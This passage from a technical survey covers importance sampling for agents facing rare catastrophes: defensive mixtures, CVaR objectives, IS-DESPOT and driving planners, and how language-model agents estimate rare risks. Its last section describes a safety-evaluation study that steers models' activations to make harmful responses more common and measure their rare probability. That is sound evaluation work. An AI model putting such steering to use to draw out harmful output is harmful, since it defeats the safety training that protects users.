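Rainforth and colleagues extend the method to unnormalised probabilities, which are correct only up to a common factor. They use a third set of samples to estimate that factor, $Z$. If $G$ and $L$ are the unnormalised average gain and loss, then

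$$E[u] = \frac{G-L}{Z}$$

In principle, this gives an exact answer with three samples. An agent that only has to decide whether to act could leave out the third set, because $Z$ is always positive and so cannot change the answer's sign.

Rainforth and colleagues tested the idea on a problem in which the most probable values contribute nothing to the average. An unknown quantity has a noisy measurement of 5, but the payoff is zero unless the quantity is above 8, where it rises steeply to a maximum of 15,000. Although they used hand-picked distributions that were good but not ideal, their squared errors were around a hundred times smaller than those of the theoretically best self-normalised method.

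Estimating gains and losses separately takes two to three times as much computation as an ordinary self-normalised estimate if each part uses as many samples as the ordinary estimate does. It can also be less accurate when all outcomes have nearly the same utility, because the errors in the numerator and denominator of a self-normalised estimate then tend to cancel, and with separate samples they don't. The method is therefore most useful when the outcomes that matter are very different from those that usually happen.

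Owen describes an alternative that needs only two sets of samples and no estimate of $Z$. It looks for the value $\mu$ at which

$$E[(u-\mu)_+] = E[(u-\mu)_-]$$

that is, the value for which the average amount above it equals the average amount below it. For the repair this means solving

$$0.999999\,(2{,}000-\mu) = 10^{-6}\,(\mu+10^9)$$

which gives a $\mu$ of about 1,000. Multiplying all the probabilities by the same factor changes both sides equally, so the answer stays the same. Owen proves that the variance can approach zero with suitable distributions, but leaves open how a program should find them.

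### Huge weights and how to guard against them

As the software project example showed, a badly chosen importance distribution can make an estimate worse. Owen warns in 2018 lecture slides that the variance can even be infinite. The problem comes from outcomes that are common in reality but rarely sampled, because they get very large weights.

Suppose a designer tunes the server agent on clean-ups, so that 99.9 per cent of its samples are disasters, and the agent then uses the same distribution to evaluate the repair. With exact weights, each sampled disaster counts as about −1,001, and each success, with a weight of about 1,001, counts as roughly +2 million. The estimates still average 1,000 in the long run. But with five samples, the agent draws only disasters 99.5 per cent of the time, estimates the repair's value at −1,001, and refuses to do it.

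All five samples have the same value, so an agent that judged its accuracy by how much they varied would be completely confident and would not notice that anything was wrong. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) warn in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that the observed variance is an unreliable test of whether an estimate has converged.

Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, proposes a simple guard, which is to draw a share $\lambda$ of the samples from the true distribution and the rest from the distribution that favours extremes, $q_0$:

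$$q(o) = \lambda\,p(o) + (1-\lambda)\,q_0(o)$$

Since $q(o)$ is at least $\lambda\,p(o)$, no weight exceeds $1/\lambda$. With many samples, the variance of a self-normalised estimate is also at most $1/\lambda$ times that of representative sampling, however bad $q_0$ is. Hesterberg generally sets $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.5, with higher values for harder problems or for answering several questions with one simulation.

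Hesterberg tested this on a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One task was to estimate the chance of a value above 2.326, which is 1 per cent, and the other was to estimate the mean. Each estimate used 40 samples with exact weights, and the distribution favouring extremes was the same bell curve centred on 2.326. The table gives the mean squared errors. Hesterberg calculated those in the first row, and the rest come from 2,000 repetitions.

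| Where the samples come from | Error in the 1% chance (squared percentage points) | Error in the mean |
|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 2.475 | 0.025 |
| Shifted distribution | 0.068 | 16.4 |
| 10% true, 90% shifted | 0.075 | 0.096 |
| 50% true, 50% shifted | 0.13 | 0.031 |

Sampling only from the shifted distribution makes the estimate of the rare event much better but the estimate of the mean much worse. Taking a tenth of the samples from the true distribution restores nearly all the accuracy lost on the mean, while reducing accuracy on the rare event very little. The error of 16.4 is too low. In theory, the shift multiplies the variance by 1,433, which would make the error about 36, but the large errors that would raise the average that high are so rare that 2,000 repetitions missed most of them.

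The guard also helps the badly tuned server agent. If on average half of its five samples come from the true distribution, it makes the right choice about the repair 81 per cent of the time instead of 0.5 per cent. It does better still if it fixes how many samples come from each distribution, as Hesterberg did. With two from the true distribution and three from the other, its samples will almost always include both success and disaster, and it will almost always choose correctly on both jobs.

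A designer may not know which of several candidate distributions is best. He and Owen (2014), in *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling*, explain that mixing them, with a correction based on their known averages, limits how much worse the result can be than if the designer had used the best candidate. Equal shares give the best guarantee but are wasteful when there are many candidates, so He and Owen show how to optimise the shares.

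### How many samples a distribution needs

Chatterjee and Diaconis give a rule for how many samples importance sampling needs. In a fairly general setting, the number is roughly

$$s \approx \exp\left(\sum_o p(o)\,\ln\frac{p(o)}{q(o)}\right)$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. With many fewer samples than the formula gives, the method will probably get some quantities badly wrong. With many more, it will be accurate for any quantity that is not dominated by rare outcomes. To find how many samples are needed to estimate a rare event's probability with a small relative error, one replaces $p$ in the formula with the distribution of outcomes given that the event happens.

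Chatterjee and Diaconis designed the rule for large problems, so it is only a rough guide for an action with two outcomes. For the server agent it gives these numbers:

| Share of samples that are disasters | Samples needed for ordinary quantities | Samples needed for the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million (representative) | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 1 |

The even split is nearly as good as the better of the other two in each column. A guarding mixture ensures something similar in general, because if no weight exceeds $1/\lambda$, the number in the middle column cannot either.

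The rule also shows why exaggerating the chance of failure at every step of a long plan is risky. Suppose each step fails independently 1 per cent of the time, but the agent simulates failure 10 per cent of the time. The divergence is about 0.071 per step and adds up across steps. The agent needs about two samples for a ten-step plan, but on the order of a thousand for a 100-step plan. If it simulated failure half the time, it would need several hundred samples even for ten steps. It is safer to exaggerate failure only at the few steps where it would do the most harm, or to take a fixed share of the samples from the true distribution.

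Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, replace the rough rule for rare events with an exact condition. If an outcome is drawn from the cases where the event happens, in their true proportions, the number of samples must be much larger than that outcome's weight divided by the event's true probability. In representative sampling every weight is 1, so an event with a probability of one in a million needs many more than a million samples. Beh and colleagues also find signs that representative sampling may converge faster than the best importance sampling when there are enough samples for both methods to work. Over-sampling is most valuable to an agent that has far too few samples to encounter the rare event by chance.

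### Caution as a preference

So far the agent has aimed to maximise expected utility, and has over-sampled extreme outcomes to estimate it. Some people want an agent to be risk-averse in a stronger sense, giving bad outcomes more influence than their probabilities warrant even when it knows the expected utility exactly.

A common way to do this is to judge actions by their conditional value at risk, which is the average utility of the worst outcomes, up to a chosen share of the total probability. (In finance, people usually state it as a loss.) Suppose two actions each have five equally likely outcomes:

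| Action | Utilities of the five outcomes | Expected utility | Conditional value at risk (worst 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | −50, 5, 20, 25, 50 | 10 | −22.5 |
| Safe | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6 | 3 |

The worst 40 per cent consists of the two worst outcomes. For the bold action their average is (−50 + 5)/2 = −22.5. An agent that maximises expected utility chooses the bold action, and one that maximises conditional value at risk chooses the safe one. If the chosen share covers only part of an outcome's probability, only that part counts. For the worst 30 per cent of the bold action, the calculation is

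$$\frac{0.2 \times (-50) + 0.1 \times 5}{0.3} \approx -31.7$$

This deliberately over-weights the worst outcomes. When the share is 40 per cent, each of the two worst outcomes gets a weight of one half instead of one fifth, and the other three get none. Taking more samples does not remove this over-weighting. By contrast, if an agent over-samples the worst outcomes but corrects for it with the right weights, its estimate for the bold action will approach 10 as the number of samples grows.

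The two aims can lead to opposite choices about the repair. An agent that judged the repair by the average utility of its worst 1 per cent of outcomes would refuse it, because those outcomes include the disaster as well as some successes and average about −98,000. It would still refuse if it averaged over a larger share, up to the worst half. Refusing would be correct by that agent's own standard, whereas an agent that refuses because it happened to sample the disaster has made a mistake by its own.

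Over-weighting therefore needs its own justification. Utility-weighted sampling is justified as a way to estimate expected utility from few samples, which is no reason to give extreme outcomes extra weight once the agent has considered them. The utility of −10⁹ should already include everything that makes losing the data bad, so extra weight would count some of that twice.

Someone might defend the extra weight by arguing that the company could not survive losing its data even once, or that nobody knows the risk is as low as one in a million. A defender of expected utility can reply that the agent should change its numbers instead, giving the loss a lower utility if it would destroy the company and a higher probability if it may be more likely than assumed. People who favour conditional value at risk have to explain why the worst outcomes should count for more even after these corrections.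 One possible reason is that the person the agent acts for cares about the worst cases in their own right.

Relying on too few samples is a poor way to make an agent cautious, because utility-weighted sampling over-samples extreme gains as well as extreme losses. For example, a gamble might lose 2,000 almost every time but have a one-in-a-million chance of winning 10⁹. Its expected utility is about −1,000, yet an agent that draws one utility-weighted sample will accept it a third of the time. An agent that judged the gamble by its worst 1 per cent of outcomes would always refuse it.

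A risk-averse agent may have good reason to over-sample bad outcomes, since only about one in 100 representative samples will come from the worst 1 per cent. It can estimate the average of those outcomes more accurately if it draws more of them and corrects for the over-sampling with importance weights. The designer can then choose how cautious the agent should be separately from how it allocates its samples.

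## Has over-sampling helped planning programs that must answer within seconds?

Over-sampling rare dangers has helped several planning programs that choose an action every second or faster. Most of the evidence comes from simulated robots and vehicles. The gains can be large when a rare danger should change what the program does, and are close to zero otherwise.

### Searching simulated futures

A self-driving car can't directly observe where a pedestrian intends to go, so it keeps a belief, which gives each possibility a probability, such as 90 per cent that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement and 10 per cent that he will cross. An online planner starts from this belief and searches a tree of simulated futures, with a branch for each action the car could take and each observation it could then make. The car carries out the first step of the best plan, observes what happens, updates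 its belief and plans again. Researchers call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

The full tree is usually too large to search. With three actions and 18 possible observations at each step, there are 54⁵, or about 459 million, ways for the next five steps to go. *DESPOT* (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016) reduces the tree by sampling. Its planner draws a fixed number of scenarios, each with a starting state and a list of random numbers that determine every later chance event, and tries out sequences of actions in each scenario. With 500 scenarios, the 459 million possibilities shrink to at most 3⁵ × 500 = 121,500. The planner also penalizes complicated plans, because they may suit only the scenarios it happened to draw. Ye and colleagues report that 500 scenarios can be enough even for some very large problems.

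DESPOT uses representative sampling, so it often misses rare events. If a pedestrian has a one-in-a-thousand chance of stepping in front of the car, a sample of 500 scenarios will omit this event 61 per cent of the time, and the planner may accelerate. The planner runs again a moment later, but by then the car may be going too fast to stop.

### How IS-DESPOT chooses its scenarios

Luo and colleagues added importance sampling to DESPOT and called the result IS-DESPOT. It draws scenarios from a distribution that favours critical events, and corrects for this with importance weights when it compares plans. One version uses exact weights and another uses self-normalised estimates.

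In utility-weighted sampling, each outcome has a known utility. A planner's starting state is different, because the same state can turn out well or badly depending on what happens next. Let $m(s)$ be the average total reward after state $s$, and $v(s)$ its variance. Luo and colleagues prove that the best importance distribution for evaluating a given plan is

$$q(s) \propto p(s)\sqrt{m(s)^2 + v(s)}$$

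If nothing after $s$ is random, the variance is zero and this reduces to the basic form of utility-weighted sampling, $p(s)\,|m(s)|$. A higher variance increases the share of samples that go to states that are tolerable on average but occasionally end in disaster.

Computing these averages and variances during planning would take too long, so Luo and colleagues estimate them beforehand. They run plain DESPOT in 50,000 simulations and record the total reward that follows each state. They then group states by a few hand-picked features, such as a robot's distance from the nearest mine, and calculate the average and variance for each group.

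In a puzzle that illustrates this, a tiger is behind the left door with a probability of 99 per cent and behind the right door otherwise. Opening the right door earns 10 if the tiger is on the left and loses 10,000 if it is on the right. The agent can also listen, which loses 1 and gives the correct side 85 per cent of the time. In the offline simulations, total reward averaged 4.36 with a variance of 7 when the tiger was on the left, and −65.84 with a variance of about 567,000 when it was on the right. The formula therefore gives 60 per cent of the samples to the state with the tiger on the right, although that state has a probability of 1 per cent. If the formula left out the variance, that state would get 13 per cent.

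IS-DESPOT came close to the best possible score with 32 scenarios, while plain DESPOT was still well short of it with 500. One likely reason is that the dangerous state becomes less probable as the agent gathers reassuring evidence. If the agent hears the tiger on the left once, the chance that it is on the right falls to about 0.18 per cent. Opening the right door is still a bad idea, with an expected utility of about −8, but 500 representative samples would miss the dangerous state 41 per cent of the time. If IS-DESPOT applied the same formula to the new belief, about 21 per cent of its samples would come from that state, so even 32 samples would almost always include it.

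### Results at one second per step

Luo and colleagues compared the planners on five simulated tasks, with at most one second of planning per step. The table gives average total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

| Task | DESPOT | IS-DESPOT, exact weights | IS-DESPOT, self-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | −2.20 | 3.70 | 3.75 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | −1.05 | −0.87 | −0.44 |
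| Mine clearance | −11.09 | −3.45 | −3.69 |
| Collecting rocks (RockSample) | 18.37 | 18.30 | 18.68 |
| Pac-Man with hidden ghosts (Pocman) | 317.90 | 315.13 | 326.92 |

In the mine-clearance task, a robot searches a grid of 100 cells, each with a 5 per cent chance of containing a mine. It gains 10 for reporting a mine correctly and loses 1,000 if it steps on one. IS-DESPOT's higher score came from setting off fewer mines. In RockSample, where a robot tries to tell good rocks from worthless ones, no rare state matters much, and the differences are within the margin of error. In the aircraft and Pac-Man tasks, only the self-normalised version was clearly better than DESPOT.

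These results agree with the server clean-up example, but none of the five tasks was designed to test a case like the urgent repair, where the risk is worth taking.

The offline simulations do not count towards the one-second limit, so the comparison somewhat favours IS-DESPOT. They also sample starting states at their natural rate. A starting state with a probability of one in a million would be absent from 50,000 runs about 95 per cent of the time, and the program could not then learn to over-sample it. The method therefore best suits dangers that are too rare to appear reliably in a few hundred online samples but common enough to appear in 50,000 offline ones. Luo and colleagues suggest repeating the process, using the importance distribution learned in each round to run the next round of simulations.

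A designer can instead choose the importance distribution by hand, but it is easy to choose a poor one. For the Pac-Man task, Luo and colleagues made the simulated ghosts chase the player more often, by the same amount at every distance. This scored 317.02, no better than plain DESPOT. The learned distribution also made the ghosts chase more often, but the increase depended on their distance from the player.

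### A vehicle among pedestrians

Luo and colleagues also tested IS-DESPOT on Scooter, a one-seat vehicle that drove around a university plaza at up to 1.2 metres a second. It planned its speed three times a second, using 100 scenarios. The researchers did not have enough driving data to learn an importance distribution, so they looked at near-collisions under plain DESPOT and found three main causes: pedestrians suddenly changing direction, the vehicle failing to slow down for several steps in a row, and distracted people walking straight into its path. They then manually raised the probability of sampling these events.

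Scooter had no collisions or near-collisions on the plaza. In a staged test, a pedestrian walked towards one building and then turned abruptly towards a garage. Plain DESPOT had sampled almost no scenarios with this turn, so it accelerated and later had to make an emergency stop. IS-DESPOT kept its speed steady and slowed down in time.

Because one staged scene is weak evidence, Luo and colleagues ran 15,000 simulated trials with each planner. IS-DESPOT's collision rate was just over a quarter of DESPOT's, with similar travel times and acceleration. Both rates were below about one in 1,000, so the difference may be between a dozen or so collisions and three or four. Raising the penalty for a collision did little to reduce the collision rate. They take this as a sign that DESPOT was failing to sample some collisions, since a penalty has no effect on a planner that never simulates the event.

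### Weights that multiply with depth

Exaggerating the chance of failure at every step of a long plan is risky for IS-DESPOT too, because a scenario's weight is the product of the weights of all its chance events. Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how far a plan's true value is likely to fall short of IS-DESPOT's estimate. The limit contains an error term proportional to $W_{\max}/K$, where

$$W_{\max} = \left(\max \frac{p}{q}\right)^{D}$$

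Here $K$ is the number of scenarios, $p/q$ is the weight of a single step and $D$ is the number of steps the planner looks ahead.

In the earlier example, each step of a plan fails 1 per cent of the time. If the planner simulates failure at each step half the time, $W_{\max}$ for ten steps is (0.99/0.5)¹⁰, so it would need about 926 times as many scenarios to compensate. If it simulates failure 10 per cent of the time, the factor is only about 2.6.

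The largest weight is 1 in representative sampling and can never be lower, so IS-DESPOT's guarantee is never better than plain DESPOT's. But the guarantee covers the worst case, and the benefits of over-sampling appear only in the experiments.

Search depth is also a problem for planners that do not over-sample disasters. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Adaptation via Annealed Importance Resampling for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, note that the variance of sampled beliefs grows exponentially as the search goes deeper. Their planner uses importance weights to adapt its samples to each simulated observation in several small steps instead of one large one.

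*LEADER* (Danesh, Cai and Hsu, 2022) over-samples only the starting state, which includes the route each nearby road user intends to take. It samples everything after that at its ordinary probability, so the weight does not depend on how far ahead the planner looks. The weight can still become large, because it is a product over the intentions of 20 road users.

LEADER also learns what to over-sample in a different way. A neural network proposes an importance distribution, and training rewards it for lowering the planner's estimate of how well the drive will go. The distribution can affect the average estimate because the planner picks whichever plan looks best in its own samples. With correct weights, it would make no difference for a fixed plan. When the samples leave out a danger, the planner's estimate tends to be too high, and the network can lower it by making the danger appear in the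 samples.

In 400 simulated test runs, LEADER had 0.007 collisions per 1,000 steps. A version of DESPOT that sampled every possible route equally often had 0.014, and one that favoured routes leading to an early collision had 0.016. Neither version of DESPOT sampled routes at their natural rate, so the results support learning what to over-sample more than they support over-sampling itself. LEADER needed about 19 hours of training, with 12 planners running at once, to overtake the better version of DESPOT.

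### Copying paths that approach a disaster

Kim, Gur and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Heuristics for Planning with Rare Catastrophic Events*, over-sample disasters without importance weights. They start from Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree from one simulated path at a time and returns more often to actions that look promising. They add path splitting, which sets one or more warning distances around a possible disaster. When a simulated path crosses one, the planner copies the path and continues each copy with fresh random events. If a copy crosses the next warning distance, the planner copies it again.

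The planner averages the results of the copies before passing the average back up the tree, so a copied path counts no more than any other. The copies improve the estimate of what happens after a close approach without exaggerating how often close approaches occur.

Kim and colleagues tested splitting on five simulated drones in a square of airspace about 5,000 feet across. One drone had lost its GPS signal and needed a new route. It earned 100 for each waypoint it passed and lost 10,000 if it came too close to another drone. The planner made two copies of a path when it came within 500 feet of another drone and two more at 200 feet. Splitting improved the average reward of all five search methods by 2.5 to 16 per cent, while computing time changed by no more than 10 per cent. Kim and colleagues chose these distances after trying several and warn that performance is sensitive to the choice.

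The rule for choosing which actions to explore made a much larger difference. Over-sampling an action's outcomes doesn't help if the search has already stopped exploring that action. A common rule gives a bonus to actions the search has tried less often, and the right bonus depends on how widely rewards can vary. Compared with the mean of the methods tested, the average reward was 72 per cent lower with a bonus suited to ordinary flight, 17 per cent higher with one suited to possible collisions, and 24 per cent higher with a method that learned which bonus to use at each point in the tree.

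Splitting also requires a disaster that develops in stages. A drone has to come within 500 feet of another before it can come within 200, so splitting can copy the simulations that reach 500 feet. In the tiger problem, the tiger is behind its door from the start, so there is no intermediate stage that shows a simulation is getting closer to disaster.

### Driving planners from 2025

*HyPlan* (Pfaffmann, Klusch and Steinmetz, 2025) compared IS-DESPOT and LEADER with its own planner in simulated scenes based on the most critical types of pedestrian accident in a German study. The table also includes NavPPO, a trained neural network that controls the car's speed without searching a tree.

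| Method | Crashes | Near misses | Time per decision | Time to reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IS-DESPOT | 18.4% | 18.9% | 251 ms | 16.9 s |
| LEADER | 12.6% | 16.7% | 267 ms | 16.7 s |
| HyPlan | 12.4% | 8.0% | 161 ms | 20.0 s |
| NavPPO | 14.6% | 10.2% | 33 ms | 12.7 s |

IS-DESPOT crashed more often than the network and took nearly eight times as long over each decision, so over-sampling was not enough to make it drive well by the standards of 2025. It is harder to tell whether over-sampling helped at all, because Pfaffmann and colleagues did not test plain DESPOT. LEADER, which learns what to over-sample, crashed about a third less often than IS-DESPOT.

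HyPlan is built on IS-DESPOT, but much of its advantage comes from other features. A neural network estimates how well each simulated situation will turn out, and the search stops early where the network's confidence is high. HyPlan's search trees contained 16 belief nodes on average, compared with 543 for IS-DESPOT. Without early stopping, HyPlan drove slightly more safely but took longer to decide. HyPlan also drives more cautiously, and it took the longest to reach its goal.

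A planner can correct for over-sampling and still underestimate a danger if the probabilities it started with were too low. Zhao and Soatto (2025), in *Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions*, argue that this is common in driving, because programs that learn from ordinary traffic rarely encounter jaywalkers or drivers who run red lights. Their planner therefore both over-samples and over-weights such behaviour. For each plan, it generates two ordinary predictions of what other road users will do and eight in which someone is likely to collide with the car, then averages all ten equally.

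The tests simulated jaywalkers and red-light violations and scored driving from 0 to 100. The method scored 86.6, compared with 79.5 for a planner that averaged only ordinary predictions and 83.5 for one that used the conditional value at risk of ordinary predictions. In the tests with a single jaywalker, the score varied with the share of hostile predictions as follows.

| Share of hostile predictions | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
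|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 79.6 | 80.5 | 83.4 | 87.1 | 87.1 | 62.1 |

The drop at the end shows why the planner needs some ordinary predictions. In half of these tests, the pedestrian crosses slowly and the car should speed up slightly to pass first, because braking makes a collision more likely. Hesterberg's defensive mixtures likewise keep a share of ordinary samples, but they also correct the weights.

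The tests favour this kind of pessimism because each includes a jaywalker or a driver who runs a red light. Zhao and Soatto do not report how their planner does on the standard benchmark, where the methods they compared it with all score between 91 and 92. The planner might brake too often in ordinary traffic.

### Cautious planners from 2026

Several planners from 2026 become more cautious by changing their objective rather than what they sample. They score each action by its conditional value at risk, the average of its worst outcomes. The tree search in *Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) records the whole range of results for each action, while ordinary tree search keeps only the average, so it can distinguish a guaranteed reward of 5 from an even chance of 10 or nothing. It had fewer catastrophic outcomes in simulated tasks where the cautious choice differs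 from the one with the best average.

But the search simulates what happens next at its natural rate, so it can miss rare disasters just as plain DESPOT does. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026) makes three existing planners risk-averse and reports that their bad outcomes were less severe than the originals'. Its error guarantees depend on the share of worst outcomes the planner considers and how far ahead it plans.

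*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) applies the same measure only to uncertainty about the current state. At each step, the planner calculates the immediate cost from the worst states it might be in, then adds up expected costs as usual. A designer can convert an existing planner by changing only the cost calculation. The sampling error does not depend on how cautious the planner is.

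A safety margin can also make up for misleading samples. In *DR2-MPPI*, Beklaryan, Barseghyan and colleagues (2026) calculate the risk of collision from sampled obstacle positions, then require extra clearance in case the predicted positions are wrong. They calculate this clearance with a formula, so it needs no more samples. In 100 simulated runs per scenario, their controller had no collisions with a ground vehicle and one with a small drone. It was the only controller tested that avoided collisions in all five runs on real hardware, although five runs are too few to support strong conclusions about rare events.

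## Can language-model agents find and weigh rare outcomes within their budget?

The mine-clearance task gives the planner the chance of a mine in each cell and the penalty for stepping on one. An agent built on a language model usually starts with much less information. If a user tells it to delete a batch of old files, it has only the request, the file names and whatever it learned in training. It has to think of the possible outcomes, estimate how likely each one is and judge how bad it would be, and usually nobody has checked those judgements against real results. It also has to decide how to divide its budget between assessing outcomes and doing the task.

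### Imagining unusual outcomes

The agent could ask its model twenty times what might happen, but many of the answers would probably be alike. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite put lighthouses in half of the 20,000 stories it wrote from the prompt "write a story". Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collect similar cases in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*. GPT-4o may pick 7 more than 60 per cent of the time when asked for a random number between 1 and 10, and a Mistral model chose the name Avery 40 times as often as it occurs in the US population.

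Much of this narrowing comes from the training that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) used problems in which the most likely token should get about 23 per cent of the probability. Models without this training gave it 28 per cent, and chat models gave it 66 per cent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the narrowing to the fact that people who rate answers during training tend to prefer familiar text.

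A model biased toward typical text may still over-sample disasters, because people write more about databases that vanished than about databases that were fine. When asked what could go wrong, it may keep returning to the same few famous failures and miss the unusual one that threatens these particular files. Evidence from stories and random numbers can't show whether models sample accidents too often or too rarely.

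Models also fail to sample at rates they can state. Hu and colleagues describe models that correctly repeat that a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time but do not produce heads at that rate. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gives an example of a model producing the digit 3 in 94.5 per cent of 200 runs, far from the target. One way around this is verbalized sampling, in which the model writes several answers with a probability for each and a program draws from the list. But an agent with such a list hardly needs to draw at random, because it can use stratification instead.

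Text-generation settings can remove rare outcomes altogether. Suppose the next word is "archive" with a probability of 99 per cent and "erase" with a probability of 1 per cent. A temperature of 0.7, which favours likely words, cuts the chance of "erase" to about 0.14 per cent. Another common setting, a top-p of 0.95, keeps only the most likely words that together make up 95 per cent of the probability. "Archive" exceeds 95 per cent by itself, so "erase" will never appear, however many samples the agent draws. In *GRAFT* (2026), changing only the rule for picking words took GPT-2, an early language model, from using almost none of the rarest words to using them 1.27 times as often as people do.

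Unless prompted, agents may not look ahead much, or may be too optimistic when they do. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports that many agents tend not to use a simulator even when it would help them foresee results. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) found that, in a simulated household, much of the benefit of imagining outcomes came from restating what the agent already knew. It also notes that agents may trust optimistic simulations and take actions that can't work. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) found that models can overestimate a plan's chance of success when they don't know what other people will do. Designers therefore have some reason to tell agents explicitly to imagine failures, whatever share of the simulations those failures should make up.

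### Putting a probability on a rare event

An agent that over-samples disasters needs their true probabilities to correct for the over-sampling. The probability a language model assigns to a sentence is the chance that the model will write those words, not the chance that the event they describe will happen. The probability of "the backup was out of date and the files were lost" changes with the phrasing and the preceding question, even if the state of the backup stays the same. The agent therefore has to estimate the chance of the event separately.

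Language models can estimate how likely common events are fairly well. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), panels of simulated experts estimated how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks, using other agents' results as a guide. Their estimates were well calibrated overall, and individual estimates were off by an average of 4 to 6 percentage points, depending on the model and the benchmark.

That would be far too inaccurate for a rare disaster. Suppose deleting the files is worth 10 if all goes well, and losing something irreplaceable is worth −5,000. If the chance of loss is 0.1 per cent, deleting them has an expected utility of

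$$0.999 \times 10 - 0.001 \times 5{,}000 \approx +5$$

If the agent puts the chance at 1 per cent, it gets about −40 and refuses. An error of less than one percentage point is enough to reverse the decision. Importance weights can't correct this, because the agent would calculate them from the same wrong probability.

Models probably also have the least information about rare events. Hu and colleagues note that models make up more information about rare medical conditions, which their training data seldom cover. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) tested how well models put likelihoods into words. GPT-5.4 had a mean calibration score of 0.96, and two Qwen3 models had 0.78 and 0.70, but the study found the other models generally miscalibrated. When the task was to convey uncertainty instead of likelihood, no model scored above 0.40.

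Models seem to act on their estimates of success. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) let models accept or decline contracts and found that their choices were roughly rational given the chances of success they had stated. Errors in such an agent's estimates will therefore affect its choices.

The agent may also not know how much an outcome matters. A user who asks it to delete old files may never have said which ones are important. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) trains models to combine their beliefs with stated utilities, and to withhold a decision when a utility is missing. For an agent with a small budget, asking the user one question could be more useful than sampling several more bad outcomes.

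### Choosing when the odds are known

Some models weigh risks well when they are given the outcomes and their probabilities. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 language models and 360 people choices between pairs of gambles. Some versions stated the odds, and others showed a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs. The researchers compared the answers with those of an ideal chooser that always picks the gamble with the higher average payoff.

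The leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) chose much like the ideal chooser, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 had correlations below 0.5, and their answers depended on the order of the options and on whether they were worded as gains or losses. The correlation for people was only 0.14, probably because the researchers picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value. Comparisons between related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the gap between models.

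Ge and colleagues also fitted a number for how each model weights small probabilities, where 1 means no distortion and lower values mean over-weighting. When the odds were stated, the three reasoning models scored between 0.81 and 0.84, close to the 0.79 for people. The same models scored 0.99 or 1.00 when they saw histories. Two conversational models, DeepSeek-Chat and GPT-4.1, scored 0.72 and 0.74 with histories. These scores are uncertain because the study used only three basic pairs of gambles, and Ge and colleagues advise against reading them as precise. The reasoning models' choices were close to ideal even when their scores suggested some distortion.

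An older survey, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, is less encouraging. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) ran 30,000 tests for 30 biases on 20 models and found each bias in at least some of them. Even so, a current reasoning model can probably do the sum if it has a correct table of outcomes. Over-sampling is meant to help with the earlier step of finding out what belongs in the table.

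### Measuring rare outputs with an altered model

Importance sampling already works well for one kind of rare event in language models, a harmful response from the model itself. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) first shows why a few test responses are not enough. The researchers gave five models 313 harmful requests, without using tricks to get round the models' safety training. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely response was harmful for 1.6 per cent of the requests, but when the researchers drew 10,000 responses per request, at least one was harmful for 74 per cent. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3 and 17.9 per cent.

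One method avoids drawing so many responses by altering the model's internal activity to make harmful responses more common. It samples from the altered model and corrects for the alteration with importance weights, which are exact because both models give exact probabilities for every token. A separate model judges which responses are harmful.

As in IS-DESPOT, the weights multiply, so the weight of a response with many tokens could easily become huge. Angell and colleagues use two safeguards. At each token they can mix in some of the original model's probabilities, as in Hesterberg's defensive mixtures. They can also return to the original model after the first few tokens, so that every later token has a weight of 1. If the original model makes up half of the mixture, no response can have a weight above 2¹⁰, or 1,024, when ten tokens come from the mixture, but the limit rises to 2¹⁰⁰ when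 100 tokens do.

The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The advantage was larger when the unwanted behaviour was rarer, as the theory predicts. The evidence is weakest for the rarest cases, because the benchmark was an estimate from 10,000 ordinary responses. A response with a probability of one in 10,000 would be absent from such a sample 37 per cent of the time, and the comparison left out requests with a benchmark of zero.

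An agent could not do this before each action, because 500 samples at 1,000 tokens each would use half a million tokens, 25 times the budget in the file-deletion example. The method also needs access to the model's parameters, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single responses from models that don't reason at length before answering. Rewording a request sometimes changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one request may not apply to a similar one. Most importantly, the method estimates what the model might write, so altering the model can't provide a weight for an event in the world, such as a backup having failed.

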